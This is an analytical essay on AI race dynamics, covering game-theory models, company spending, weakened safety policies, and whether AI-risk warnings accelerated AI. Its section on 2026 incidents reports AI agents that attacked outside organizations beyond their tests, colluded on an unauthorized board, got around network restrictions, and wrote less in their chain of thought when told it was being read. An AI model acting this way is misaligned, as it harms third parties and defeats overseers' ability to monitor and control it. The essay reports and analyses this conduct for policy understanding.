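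In the model, laboratories choose once and at the same time, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. No government punishes carelessness, and laboratories care about deaths outside their walls only as far as those deaths affect their own payoffs. Small changes in the model's numbers can move the risk from 50% to zero, so its percentages are no guide to the real danger.

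The model also leaves out time and computing hardware. It explains why rivals might take fewer precautions, but it can't show whether rivalry makes AI arrive sooner, which is the other half of the harm from acceleration.

### What newer models change

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own stock into speed, and the risk rises.

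They also found a critical market size above which AGI is a losing bet, yet firms still race. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out as hard as one still racing, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain how the head of a company could sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it.

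In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always raise the risk. When there are few firms, they may spend some of the extra resources on safety. "The race for compute" can mean more competitors or more compute for each of them, and the second could make AI safer.

In both of these models, firms cannot watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of technology. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. The same is true if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

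Openness therefore helps in this model, although it did harm in the earlier one. A laboratory that chooses only once uses what it knows about a rival to decide how much safety to give up. Laboratories that can respond to each other may also use that knowledge to reward restraint. But more openness does not always help, because when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each laboratory to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

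*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can speed up or slow down whenever they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but steady racing no longer is. In between, firms may do either, depending on what they expect of each other.

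One of their numerical examples falls in the middle range. By their formulas, two level firms would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But if a firm slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing too, so neither firm wants to slow down first.

Hassabis and Amodei described much the same situation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Hassabis said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that. If they meant it, each would stop provided the other did, so the race is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. They mainly need a way to be sure that the other will stop too. This is harder when companies keep their best models secret, because one company can build up a lead before the others notice.

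*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how racing and cooperating affect the transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete the transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much compute they put into capability research, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The rule is the one that maximizes the laboratories' own joint payoff, without counting anyone else's losses, so they would choose the slower pace out of self-interest if they could decide together.

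The three laboratories acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory in the race would require a reduction of 8.3 points, partly because it bears only a third of the hazard it adds, but mostly because delay would put it behind in the competition for customers.

These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, and he set the strength of competition at a level that would lead them to choose this. The model therefore can't be evidence that competition is that strong.

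Gan's model is more useful for comparing policies. In late September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan calculates that raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because safer laboratories would race harder.

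Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can do alone. They expect rivals to slow down if a firm convincingly commits to caution, but in Gan's main scenario, rivals ignore a small slowdown and only partly follow a large one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the analysis covered 338 people. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

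Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. In analyses that weren't planned in advance, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often than those in the lead, though that result was statistically weaker. Critics think laboratories behave this way, but the unplanned findings need to be replicated, and a volunteer who risks a setback in a game is in a very different position from a chief executive who risks other people's lives.

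### What the companies are spending

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. That quarter's spending equalled 84% of their total for 2024. Each company has also raised its spending plan for 2026 since the year began.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
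|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Most of this money goes to chips and data centers, and even these companies no longer cover it all from earnings. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on data centers in Tennessee.

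OpenAI's computing commitments far exceed its income. It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At the end of November its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's plan. NDTV Profit puts the target at around $62 billion. The company also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

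Earlier reports put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains that this was about $20 billion too high because investors had tried to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own, including sales made through cloud companies.

A company in this position has strong reasons to release its next model soon. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers, and the company is preparing models for new markets, including cybersecurity. Critics can reasonably worry that OpenAI needs money and plans to earn some of it in a field where its own agents have already caused trouble.

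But spending on data centers is a poor measure of recklessness. Much of the equipment runs existing models for customers, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other companies. The race may also slow down without anyone deciding to slow it, if investors stop funding it. Finance.ua reports that the four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results.

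### Whether competition weakened safety practice

The *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers just days to check its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities had come to light only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. It may well have, but automated tests are better at finding known dangers than new ones.

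Days later, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Rodriguez points to a new clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. As conditions for doing so, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's safety rules depend partly on its least careful rival, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

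Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the testing report because the company itself made its caution depend on its position in the race. The decision is understandable, since the overall risk might not fall if Anthropic stopped alone and less careful companies took its place.

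The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is harder to judge. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Yet OpenAI had earlier held back its biggest training run for weeks to improve security, so speed was not its only concern.

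There is therefore clearer evidence that the companies weakened their promises than that they became less careful in practice. Both voluntarily halted some work in the summer of 2026. But they did so after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and the promises they had weakened were meant to make them stop before that kind of harm occurred.

### The agents that broke out in 2026

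Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

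On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. It blamed misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Malware made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

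That month, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. On September 20, another of its agents got around network restrictions during a training run and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

The known harm is small compared with what critics of the race fear. The agents entered the systems of a handful of organizations without permission, and security staff had to investigate and clean up. The incidents matter more as evidence about stronger agents, and what we can infer from them depends on what caused them.

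A misconfiguration let Anthropic's models reach real organizations, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked them, or why hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. The most likely reason is how companies train such agents. An agent rewarded for high scores learns to look for anything that raises its score, including things its makers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

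A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports this explanation. Its researchers put a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the public version of Astra has its filters on.

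Haste is harder to prove. One would expect mistakes like OpenAI's late discovery and Anthropic's long-running configuration errors from companies that run tests faster than they can supervise them, but also from a company without rivals that was doing something new. A message from a manager rejecting stronger isolation because it would delay a release would be good evidence that the race was to blame.

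If a badly configured test caused the incidents, a company can fix it in days without slowing its research. But if the problem lies in how the agents learn and gets worse as they become more capable, faster development puts more dangerous agents into laboratories before anyone knows how to correct them. The incidents are evidence against the race mainly to the extent that this second explanation is right.

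### The case for racing anyway

Defenders of the race argue that revenue pays for safety work. Without customers, a laboratory could not afford frontier models or many people to study them. UChicago Harris reports that research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives this some support. They found that extra resources can improve safety if there are few competitors, and they suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But OpenAI loses a great deal of money and owes far more for computing than it earns, so new revenue may pay for chips rather than safety research.

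The race may also have made useful safety research possible sooner, if Amodei is right that researchers can learn little about dangerous models from weak ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this a reason for optimism but notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The argument also supports building powerful models more than it supports racing to build them, because safety researchers need access to one strong model and gain much less when four other companies rush to release similar ones.

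Others point out that AI has so far done little damage compared with the warnings. That record is evidence against claims that the models of 2026 would already cause a catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. In Gan's racing scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe, three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Even if the scenario were true, there would be about a 71% chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe.

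The most influential defense of racing is that somebody else would build the same systems anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Against Racing to AGI* both dispute this. The second argues that international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits countries hope to gain from racing, at much less risk.

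If Aschenbrenner is right about foreign rivals, the American race has added less to the total risk than it seems, because much of the danger would have come from abroad a little later. The length of that delay matters a lot. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its models.

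A year is far too short for the 69-month schedule in Gan's other paper. But he also calculated that if the laboratories agreed on a common rule that delayed them by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%. On those assumptions, foreign competition is a good reason to reject a five-year slowdown, but it doesn't justify American companies racing each other at full speed.

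## The view that the warnings sped AI up

Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky accuses companies like Altman's of risking everyone's life. But Yudkowsky accepts part of the charge. He and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had some effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret".

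A warning about superhuman AI also promotes the idea that it can be built, because people have to believe that before they can fear it. Those who were convinced could stay away from the field, try to build a safer machine first, or invest. Emails and memoirs show that some tried to build one and some invested. It is much harder to tell what would have happened if they had never heard the warning.

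### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had already given talks about its dangers. The company had no product or revenue, and almost every investor turned it down. Hassabis later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard", according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026).

MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder, the investor Peter Thiel, at a conference it had organized. Hassabis spent a year preparing his pitch. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about it at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reported. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for much AI safety research, wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn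 and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The link between Yudkowsky and AI funding is therefore well documented, but his warnings may not fully explain it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces Thiel's early AI investments to Yudkowsky's influence, and Yudkowsky had at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI.

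Without Thiel, DeepMind's founders might have found another investor a year later, or given up and taken jobs at Google. Nobody has estimated how long the delay would have been. Even a long delay might not have held back chatbots much, because DeepMind paid little attention to language models until about 2020. Google researchers with no connection to AI safety invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. DeepMind probably affected the timing of ChatGPT's release mainly by frightening the people who founded OpenAI.

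### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The podcast episode *The Scouts* recounts a gathering in early 2015 that brought AI builders such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever together with people who feared AI, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Elon Musk. On May 25 that year, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

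*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes that email and many others, which show that safety was part of the plan from the start. Altman wrote in June that it should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the company to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders also worried about who would own AI, a separate fear from losing control of it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's co-founders as saying he was "concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". Musk could have objected to Google owning the most powerful technology in the world without having read Bostrom's warnings, so the warnings explain only part of the decision.

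OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began before OpenAI had done any research. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his new staff. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He had persuaded his colleagues to announce a commitment of $1 billion, since $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In the end Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and everyone else together gave it over $90 million, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

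Some people in the AI risk community objected at once. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander and warned him that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building AI. OpenAI did later share less, but by then it was leading the race its founders had feared Google would win.

The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that what OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and that the boom in giant language models could only have started there. Google had the transformer first and chose not to build very large models aggressively, which gives her some support. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, replies in *What just happened?* (2026) that Hao ignores Moore's law. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a few years later many companies could have afforded a model that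 only OpenAI would pay for in 2020.

### What $30 million bought

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds much of the AI safety field, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Critics often cite this as proof that the AI safety movement helped fund the AI race. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided the money, acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art.

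Open Philanthropy made the grant to gain influence over OpenAI. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's official explanation of the grant, *OpenAI general support* (2017), describes the start of a partnership. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Hoffman doubted that the seat was worth the price. By contrast, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) that the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made.

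The money probably sped AI up very little. It arrived more than a year after OpenAI's launch, so it can't have created the company. It was roughly a fifth of everything the non-profit raised, if the figures above include it, and Musk later wrote that OpenAI needed billions a year. An account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* describes Altman's attitude to the offer as friendly but relaxed ("no worries if not"). The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, because a researcher who feared AI could now join OpenAI with the approval of the field's main funder.

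### Scaling in the name of safety

Ngo's essay is the most detailed account of what those researchers did. Alec Radford and Sutskever led the work on GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, and Ngo mentions no safety motive for it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed for the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed better models. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". His colleague Geoffrey Irving remembered that the team had struggled to make models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

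Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Many OpenAI researchers doubted this would work, and some wanted to grow the models more gradually, according to a passage from Hao's book in henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Amodei's team also published the scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Investors could now estimate how much better a bigger model would be before paying for it, which made large investments much less risky.

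Not all safety researchers agreed with this. Paul Christiano, the most influential of them at OpenAI, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Irving then took the idea to a competitor, DeepMind, which he joined in 2019. Its leaders thought an AI needed to act in some environment, real or simulated, and that language alone would not be enough. Irving argued that language already contains most of what people have learned about the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind would surely have noticed GPT-3 without him, but it might have started its own model some months later.

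### How human feedback made ChatGPT usable

A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably answer questions. Asked for a recipe, it may continue with a list of other requests for recipes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this in three steps:

1. People compare several answers from the model and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like.
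3. The first model trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) why he worked on RLHF. He expected that aligning an AI would require people to judge its actions, and that simple versions of the method would eventually fail, for example because people cannot judge what they don't understand. But he thought the simple version had to work before anyone could study the harder problem. OpenAI tested it on simple simulated tasks in 2017 and had applied it to language models by 2019. Some of the team then began putting it into products.

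ChatGPT combined this work with another safety project, WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. John Schulman, whose team had built WebGPT, argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join. One of Ngo's former colleagues described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

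Christiano doubts that RLHF was responsible for ChatGPT's success. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and based on a much better model than most people had tried. He also thinks OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same result by training it to imitate good conversations written by people.

The evidence is slightly against him. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, points out that a model trained to please raters would do well in such a test. Ngo's other example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so strangely in early 2023 that few companies would have wanted to sell it. He says it had no RLHF, but the commenters on Christiano's post who first made this argument were relying on an outsider's guess. Hassabis, who had expected the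 method to fail at DeepMind, later said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

RLHF made the underlying model's knowledge easy to use, and therefore worth a lot of money, but added little to that knowledge. Under the definitions used for the four claims about delay, it sped up deployment directly and capability development indirectly, through the investment that followed.

### Anthropic

Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Their first paper described a general assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless, and called it a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was building a new product to have something to align. Anthropic later replaced some of the human feedback used in training with feedback from AI, which also made training easier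 to expand.

Anthropic held back its first Claude until after ChatGPT appeared, and Ngo gives it credit for that. The company's founding added a strong competitor to the field but not new talent, since its founders would probably have gone on building larger models if they had stayed at OpenAI. In most of the models of racing, a strong new competitor leads every laboratory to spend more of its effort on speed, but nobody has estimated the effect in months.

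### Free publicity

The warnings may also have helped companies whose leaders never believed them. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), argues that people who announced that AGI was close gave the laboratories "essentially free publicity". Investors made these companies rich after hearing that they were about to build the most important machine in history. Officials, told that the same machine would decide the fate of nations, wanted to control it.

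Marcus's example is the dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Defense Department. Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop. Hegseth rejected those terms and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps" partly because people in Washington had spent years hearing that AI was vital to the nation's survival, but he offers no direct evidence for this.

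Marcus also thinks the forecasts were wrong. His essay includes a long list, drafted in the summer of 2025, of things that language models could not do, though newer models can now do many of them. But the publicity would have had its effect whether or not the forecasts were true. Ngo's example of Leopold Aschenbrenner is clearer than the example of Hegseth. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that AGI was near and dangerous, and started an investment fund named after the essay in which he said so. According to Ngo, the fund recently put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

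Publicity from the warnings can explain only so much of the investment boom, because ChatGPT set it off months before the pause letter of March 2023 and the statement on extinction that May. Investors had also seen a product that 100 million people were using, which is usually a better reason to invest than a warning. Publicity is a more convincing explanation for the years before 2022, when people like Thiel had only the idea to go on.

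### How far the date moved

Few people have put numbers on any of this. The table shows three guesses, the first two by Christiano and the third by a critic of Anthropic.

| What would have been missing | What would have arrived later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| OpenAI as a whole | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

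Christiano reached the first figure by guessing that he had sped up the whole field by a few tenths of a percent. For scale, 0.3% of three years is a little more than three days.

The second came from an argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. He put total spending on AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano replied that an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. Habryka answered that money spent after ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI and probably counted three to five times as much. Applying Habryka's multiplier to Christiano's figure gives 3 to 10 weeks.

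Habryka and Christiano were writing in early 2023, and the sums now look small. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend at least $720 billion on capital projects in 2026. If ChatGPT caused even a tenth of that, it added $72 billion in one year, seven times Habryka's estimate. The companies would have spent some of that money later even without ChatGPT, but unless that is true of nearly all of it, Christiano's estimate of "1 to 4 weeks" is probably too low.

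The third guess conflicts with the first two less than it seems to, because it concerns the first popular chatbot, whereas Christiano was estimating when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. If laboratories that started late had better chips and caught up, the date of the chatbot could move by years and the date of transformative AI by only months.

A piece of speculative fiction, posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), imagines such a history. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google researchers still invent the transformer, but it spreads as dull office software. In 2025 companies use weak language models to answer customers and write purchasing emails, and nobody calls the models intelligent. Then hobbyists discover that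 larger models work much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. By early 2027 the companies are spending billions on chips far better than those of 2024, and within months they build models as capable as any in the real world. Nobody has researched whether such models might deceive their users, and people gradually hand over control without noticing.

In this story, the warnings brought chatbots forward by years but barely changed the date of dangerous AI. The author says that none of it is evidence. The rapid catch-up also depends on a convenient fictional event. During the pandemic, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines licenses its technology to its customers, so chips are plentiful when the boom begins. In reality, much of the money for new chip factories came from the AI boom. Without the boom, there might have been far fewer advanced chips in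 2027, and the laboratories would have caught up more slowly.

### What the defenders say

Defenders of the safety researchers often begin by arguing that large language models were going to make money, so somebody would have built them. That must be true over a long enough period. Christiano also thinks that people generally exaggerate how much any single event changes the course of a technology. If OpenAI's founding, Google's caution, the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT had all mattered as much as people claim, their combined effect would be larger than the total change that actually occurred.

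Ngo and Habryka answer that the "somebody else" was usually another worried researcher. Habryka says that before ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused laboratory outside OpenAI with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Irving led the equivalent project at DeepMind. Each researcher could use the excuse that the others would go ahead without him, but the others were using the same excuse. If they had all refused, the next person to do the work might have been years behind.

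Christiano's other defense is that safety researchers were a small part of the field and mostly weren't trying to speed it up, so they can't have contributed much of the total progress. Critics reply that the relevant group is the few researchers who were trying to build AGI in the 2010s, and that people who feared AGI made up a large share of them.

Suppose 10,000 people were improving AI, and 100 of them, or 1%, came from the safety community. If only 200 of the 10,000 thought AGI was possible soon and worked towards it, and 80 of those were from the safety community, it supplied 40% of the people doing that work. These numbers are invented, but Ngo's memories of DeepMind suggest that such people were rare. In 2019 the safety researcher Jan Leike gave a talk there arguing that AGI might be about six years away, and Ngo thinks almost nobody except Legg sympathized. The DeepMind team most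 focused on building AGI also had trouble recruiting scientists.

If the critics are right, the effect should have shrunk since 2019. Thousands of researchers now work openly on AGI, so one more person who takes it seriously speeds up progress much less than Irving did then.

Some defenders accept that the researchers sped AI up but argue that this was good. They say gradual progress with early, weak models reduced the compute overhang, which is the computing power that builds up while development is held back and then allows a sudden jump. Ngo thinks this argument became an excuse for researchers to work on whatever they already wanted to.

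Others argue that without the movement there might be no field of AI safety, no outside evaluators, and no lab heads who will say in public that their products could kill everyone. They say anyone who blames the movement for Anthropic should also credit it with these. In an interview quoted in another copy of the grant discussion, Karnofsky said OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* asked whether people would rather have AGI with no warning, or a warning that also made AGI come sooner.

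That is a reasonable defense of the movement, but it gives up the claim that the movement slowed AI. Ngo isn't sure that faster AI has been bad for the world. He objects that people who set out to reduce a danger did the opposite, and that their friends were too polite to tell them.

### Which way the sign points

If the warnings sped AI up, critics like Andreessen have the wrong sign, because the cost of delay is then negative. Suppose the warnings brought chatbots forward by eight months. Without them, Americans in March 2026 would have had only the benefits they actually had in July 2025, when the surveys put the value at $116 billion a year. In March 2026 it was $172.3 billion, so the cost of delay would be:

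$116 billion − $172.3 billion = −$56.3 billion a year

If the warnings sped AI up, they also brought its benefits sooner, so anyone who thinks that delay kills patients would have to credit Yudkowsky with saving lives. People who fear a catastrophe would also have to count the movement among its possible causes.

The warnings may also have sped AI up in one period and slowed it down in another. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from 2010 to 2022, when a few worried people built companies and models. Claims that the warnings caused delay usually concern the years since 2023, when far more people were worried, including some members of parliaments and hospital boards. For example, a hospital could have received a useful model twelve months early because Altman and Musk were afraid of Google, then lost three months because its own directors were afraid of AI, which would still leave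 its patients nine months ahead.

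## What was actually delayed, and who caused it

Companies hold models back for many reasons. A chatbot may insult customers, break a privacy law, cost too much to run or not work well enough. The AI risk community caused a delay only if it would have been shorter, or would not have happened, had nobody feared extinction or loss of control. Judging that takes some guesswork, because companies' stated reasons are not fully reliable. A company looks better if it says it is making sure a model is safe than if it admits the model kept making mistakes, and calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound impressive.

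### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

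OpenAI called its decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model an experiment, and said that AI researchers would eventually have to agree on what was safe to publish. It didn't list extinction among the possible harms, but Amodei, one of GPT-2's creators, was among those at OpenAI who worried about far more powerful systems. So the AI risk community probably had a lot to do with this delay. Users lost little, because GPT-2 couldn't reliably answer a question.

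Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but opened it to the general public only in March 2023, as the basis of its chatbot Bard. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release. Executives refused, at least once saying that the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

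"Safety" here mostly meant that the chatbot might say something false or offensive under Google's name. This was a reasonable commercial fear, since Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023 after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake. Some of the pressure on Google came from researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias and misinformation and often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The AI risk community had little to do with LaMDA's 22 months in the laboratory. That delay probably deprived the public of more benefit than any other before 2026, because most people had no chatbot of this kind until ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

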